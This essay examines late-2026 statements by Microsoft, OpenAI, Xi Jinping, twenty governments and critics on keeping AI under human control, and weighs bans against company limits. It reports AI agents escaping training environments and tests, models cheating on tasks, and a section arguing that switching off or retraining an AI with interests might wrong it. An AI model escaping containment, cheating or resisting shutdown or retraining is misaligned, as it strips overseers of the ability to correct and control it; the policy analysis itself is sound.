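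THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second rule addresses what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident. An inspector could test it by setting a task that a model can complete only by cheating and seeing whether it gives up.

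The code commits Microsoft to very little so far. Microsoft wrote the rules and can rewrite them, and a written rule doesn't ensure that a trained model will follow it. ControlAI raised the first of these objections against companies' scaling policies in 2023.

Suleyman also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. He can consistently support both the code and the declaration, since a code that made models reliably obedient might help meet the declaration's condition. But someone who read only the code would not guess that its sponsor had endorsed a prohibition.

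### "We would rather never build superintelligence"

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the day Andy Burnham told MPs that humans had to remain in control. They give human control as the reason both to keep building smarter AI, which they consider imperative, and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

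OpenAI writes that it would "rather never build superintelligence" if building it meant that people lost control of their future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles that follow from this position. AI companies should agree on shared limits, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each limit.

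The sentence about never building superintelligence is weaker than it sounds, just as someone who would rather never drive than drive drunk has not promised to give up driving. Altman and Brockman don't propose a first limit, name anyone to check that companies keep to it, or set a penalty for breaking it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short comment on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

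The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence doesn't name a judge either, so Downes's complaint partly applies to the campaigners too. But the institute's prohibition would stay in place until somebody showed that its conditions had been met, whereas OpenAI's proposal lets companies carry on until they agree on a limit.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the words that actually came next in a text of *n* words, then

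perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*]

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Models predict pieces of words rather than whole words, but the arithmetic is the same. Lower perplexity is better, and OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

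Perplexity is at best a measure of capability. Two models with the same score could differ in whether they accept being switched off. It is also hard to turn into a limit "relative to people", because language models have for years been better than people at predicting the next word. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, objects that the score misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. OpenAI's other suggestion, that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, is closer to a test of control.

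Some evidence suggests that OpenAI means what it says. According to the post, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and the pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI gives this as a reason for shared rules, since a careful company would otherwise fall behind.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an August post for ControlAI co-written with Andrea Miotti, criticizes OpenAI for reportedly dismantling the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. A week earlier, ControlAI had covered OpenAI's admission that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models. A company that promises to stop at a threshold needs people to check whether its models have reached it.

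Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic made more specific promises than OpenAI on the same day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He put off training the company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait is short, but outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps to it, while nobody can yet tell whether OpenAI has exceeded its limit.

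### Xi Jinping and the Call for Control

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He said much the same at the White House on 24 September before talks with Donald Trump, and added that China and the United States share responsibility for this (Life.ru, *Си Цзиньпин*, 2026).

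In his Shanghai speech, he asked for cooperation on rules and technical standards, with an important role for the United Nations, but did not commit China to any limit on what its companies may build. He also urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far on AI or put one country's security above others', which sounds like a complaint about American restrictions on technology. He encouraged open-source AI, which is hard to reconcile with control because nobody can switch off every copy of a downloaded model.

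*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* comes closest to using the campaigners' slogan as its title. The president and prime minister of Finland issued it on 21 September 2026 with leaders or foreign ministers from 19 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody on the original list was from the United States, China, Britain or France.

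The signatories state that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". They want companies to accept compulsory testing before release and to let independent evaluators in. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could verify compliance and call states together when AI passes certain thresholds. They don't ask UN members to commit to creating it, and the text doesn't commit the states that meet to stopping anybody.

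The call still had some effect on diplomacy. Seven weeks later, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed it among the efforts that had laid the groundwork for cooperation. The first commitment in Paris was to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. Any company can join that framework without giving up the pursuit of superintelligence.

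Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' call, saying it was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage the risks alone. He considered the proposed institution an excellent first step, along with a recent suggestion by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that inspectors work inside their companies. But he wanted binding oversight, and he warned governments not to create a "liability shield", which could let a company that had passed the official tests avoid being sued when its system did harm. He also asked for investment in technology that lets countries check how others use AI chips, since the United States and China would need it before either could trust a treaty.

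### Staying in control without a ban

Some people who want control and oppose a ban do not sell AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". They believe this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

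Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because they first had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, first in turning new methods into products and then in getting people to use them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

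The delay is longest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make hospitals and regulators cautious, and self-driving cars took over two decades to develop for similar reasons. The delay gives people time to notice and correct failures. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

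Narayanan and Kapoor treat control as an ordinary job and expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. They don't plan for superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. The campaigns' inconsistent definitions give this criticism some support. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society resilient.

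Their argument depends on the risks coming mainly from using AI rather than developing it. The incidents of summer 2026 count against this, because they began in testing or development. AI companies can also use their own models for research without waiting for cautious customers, so the factors that usually slow adoption would not slow recursive self-improvement very much.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, as Britain's AI minister did, that better security would probably have prevented the incidents. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute them either, since they allow for sudden progress in methods and doubt only that such progress would quickly transform the economy.

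Narayanan and Kapoor offer their forecast as the median outcome and admit they could be wrong. A campaigner can reply that a one-in-ten chance of being wrong is too high if the result is irreversible. This reply persuades only people who think a ban would reduce the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would.

### Whose control?

If a police force uses an obedient superintelligence to read every citizen's messages, the machine is under human control, and the police are using it to control the citizens. Better technical control makes this danger worse, because an obedient machine is more useful to a tyrant than an erratic one.

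Altman makes a version of this criticism himself. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise calls for keeping powerful systems under human control and spreading power beyond a few companies, governments or individuals.

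Altman is right about the danger, but he runs one of the few companies he is warning about. OpenAI's remedies are competition between companies and wide access to the technology. Wide access gives people more choice, but a customer who can use ChatGPT has no vote on what OpenAI trains next. Wide access can also conflict with controllability. If a million people each had a powerful system, no one of them would rule the rest, but nobody could recall all the systems if they proved dangerous. Xi's support for open-source AI raises the same problem.

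Most campaigners reply that the public must share control, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes concentrated power. ControlAI replies instead that if nobody may build a superintelligence, nobody can use one to dominate everyone else. Miotti argued in TIME in September that governments must prohibit superintelligence "while we still can". That phrase suits this argument too, because a government might find it much harder to forbid superintelligence once a company or a rival state already had it.

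A ban doesn't entirely remove the problem because, as Dean Ball worried, somebody has to enforce it. An inspector who can stop a training run has a great deal of power over AI companies, but it is mostly the power to say no. The owner of an obedient superintelligence could use it to run an economy or an army. Abuse of the inspector's power looks easier to survive than abuse of the owner's, provided that inspectors can't build the banned system themselves.

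### Should people be in control at all?

The physicist Will Marshall believes people should start to imagine a world in which humans and AI systems coexist and neither controls the other, according to the Croatian newspaper article *Ljudska rasa nije spremna za dolazak superinteligencije* (Fišić, 2026). His view rejects the goal that Xi, OpenAI and ControlAI share.

Someone might agree with Marshall because they expect that control over a superintelligence will fail and that trying to keep it would start a fight people would lose. Someone else might agree for a moral reason. If an AI system could suffer, or had plans that mattered to it, switching it off or retraining it to want something else might wrong it. We wouldn't accept "always under our control" as a policy towards another group of people, and even dog owners may not treat their dogs however they like.

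The moral objection depends on whether AI systems have interests, which nobody knows how to establish. A chatbot's statement that it wants to live is weak evidence, because it learned to write from people who do want to live. But the objection doesn't require certainty. If there were a fair chance that a system could suffer, a decent owner would avoid treating it cruelly, much as many people avoid cruelty to crabs without being sure that crabs can suffer.

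Those under control can also have interests of their own, as small children plainly do. Parents justify controlling them partly by their immaturity and partly by using that control for their good. A defender of the slogan could say that people need similar authority over AI while they can't tell which systems are trustworthy. But the word "always" weakens this defense. Parents expect to give up control eventually, whereas Xi doesn't expect people to give up control of AI, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration calls human control non-negotiable.

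Supporters of a ban have a better answer than the companies do. If a superintelligence might have interests that conflict with ours, people can avoid both being ruled by it and enslaving it by not building it. A company that builds one and keeps it under control has to hope that it has no interests, or that its interests happen to match the company's. The supporters' answer doesn't help with existing AI systems, if any of those have interests.

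Marshall's alternative also has a weakness. Two roughly equal neighbours don't need to control each other, but a superintelligence would be far more powerful than people. It would choose whether to leave them alone, so people would depend on its goodwill as much as they would under Druzin and colleagues' benevolent but uncontrolled machine.

### Did the campaigns win the argument or lose the word?

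The slogan's spread may mean that campaigners have made human control the standard by which everyone must now defend AI, so that even OpenAI has to explain how it would meet it. It may also mean that the word "control" has become so broad that it can describe either a ban or a company's promise to be careful.

| Who | What they would do | Who would check | Could a company build a superintelligence that people can control? |
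|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's draft code | Train its own models to put human control first | Microsoft | Yes |
| OpenAI | Agree with other companies on limits that loosen over time | Nobody named | Yes, once its safeguards are good enough |
| Xi Jinping | Cooperate on rules and standards | Nobody named | Yes |
| Call for Control | Test models before release and explore a new institution | Independent evaluators | Yes |
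| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit it until scientists and the public agree | Nobody named | Only after both agree |
| ControlAI's British bill | Prohibit it by criminal law | Government and courts | Only if it could not defeat the authorities |

Some of the wording is too old to have come from the campaigns. In 2021, two years before the pause letter, China's national ethics norms required AI to stay under human control. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2023 that the public should democratically decide the limits and goals of powerful AI, and that users should have "a lot of control" within those limits. They wrote this after the pause letter but before ControlAI existed.

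The Call for Control doesn't credit campaigners either. It mentions warnings from scientists and executives, and AI systems that had broken into real computers. ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers in only two of the 20 countries represented, Canada and Germany. The Future of Life Institute may have reached more of them, but the simplest explanation for the word "control" is that developers had been losing control of their AI agents, which had escaped from tests throughout the summer.

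OpenAI's argument supports the first reading better than its vocabulary does. Altman and Brockman now write that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Anthony Aguirre had already made that case in *Control Inversion*. Altman and Brockman also accept that there should be a limit on capability itself, which is much closer to what campaigners want than a promise of better safeguards. But they may have reached these views independently of Aguirre, since they have watched their own agents escape.

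Campaigners can also use such statements against the companies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained" recursive self-improvement. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, reports that within hours lawmakers in Washington were quoting him to argue for a ban. But Wang's wording still allows a company to say that its own self-improvement has constraints. Altman also qualifies his warning about losing control. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that to him pacing AI development does not mean stopping innovation.

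The best evidence for the first reading would be drafts, emails or records of meetings showing that officials and executives took their wording or their limits from campaigners. Failing that, a researcher could count how often politicians spoke of controlling AI before and after campaigners began work in their country, and compare this with countries that had no campaign. The researcher would have to allow for the Hugging Face incident, which politicians everywhere heard about at the same time. If OpenAI backed a law with a numerical limit and an outside inspector, that would be stronger evidence than its use of the word, because the company would have adopted part of the demand as well.

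To test the second reading, researchers could show people the key sentences from OpenAI, the Call for Control and ControlAI with the names removed, and ask which writer wants a ban. If people did no better than chance, they could no longer infer a writer's policy from the word "control". Legislators' votes would be even better evidence. If they cited companies' promises about control when they rejected a ban, the shared slogan would be helping the campaigners' opponents. Britain is already a weaker example, since its government turned down Alex Sobel's bill in September and adopted "control at every level" as a principle in November.

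The evidence so far supports the second reading for the word itself and the first for part of the argument. A politician can promise human control without saying whether they would stop a company that couldn't demonstrate it. ControlAI's own home page is more explicit, with a headline about extinction and, directly below it, a call to prohibit superintelligence (ControlAI).
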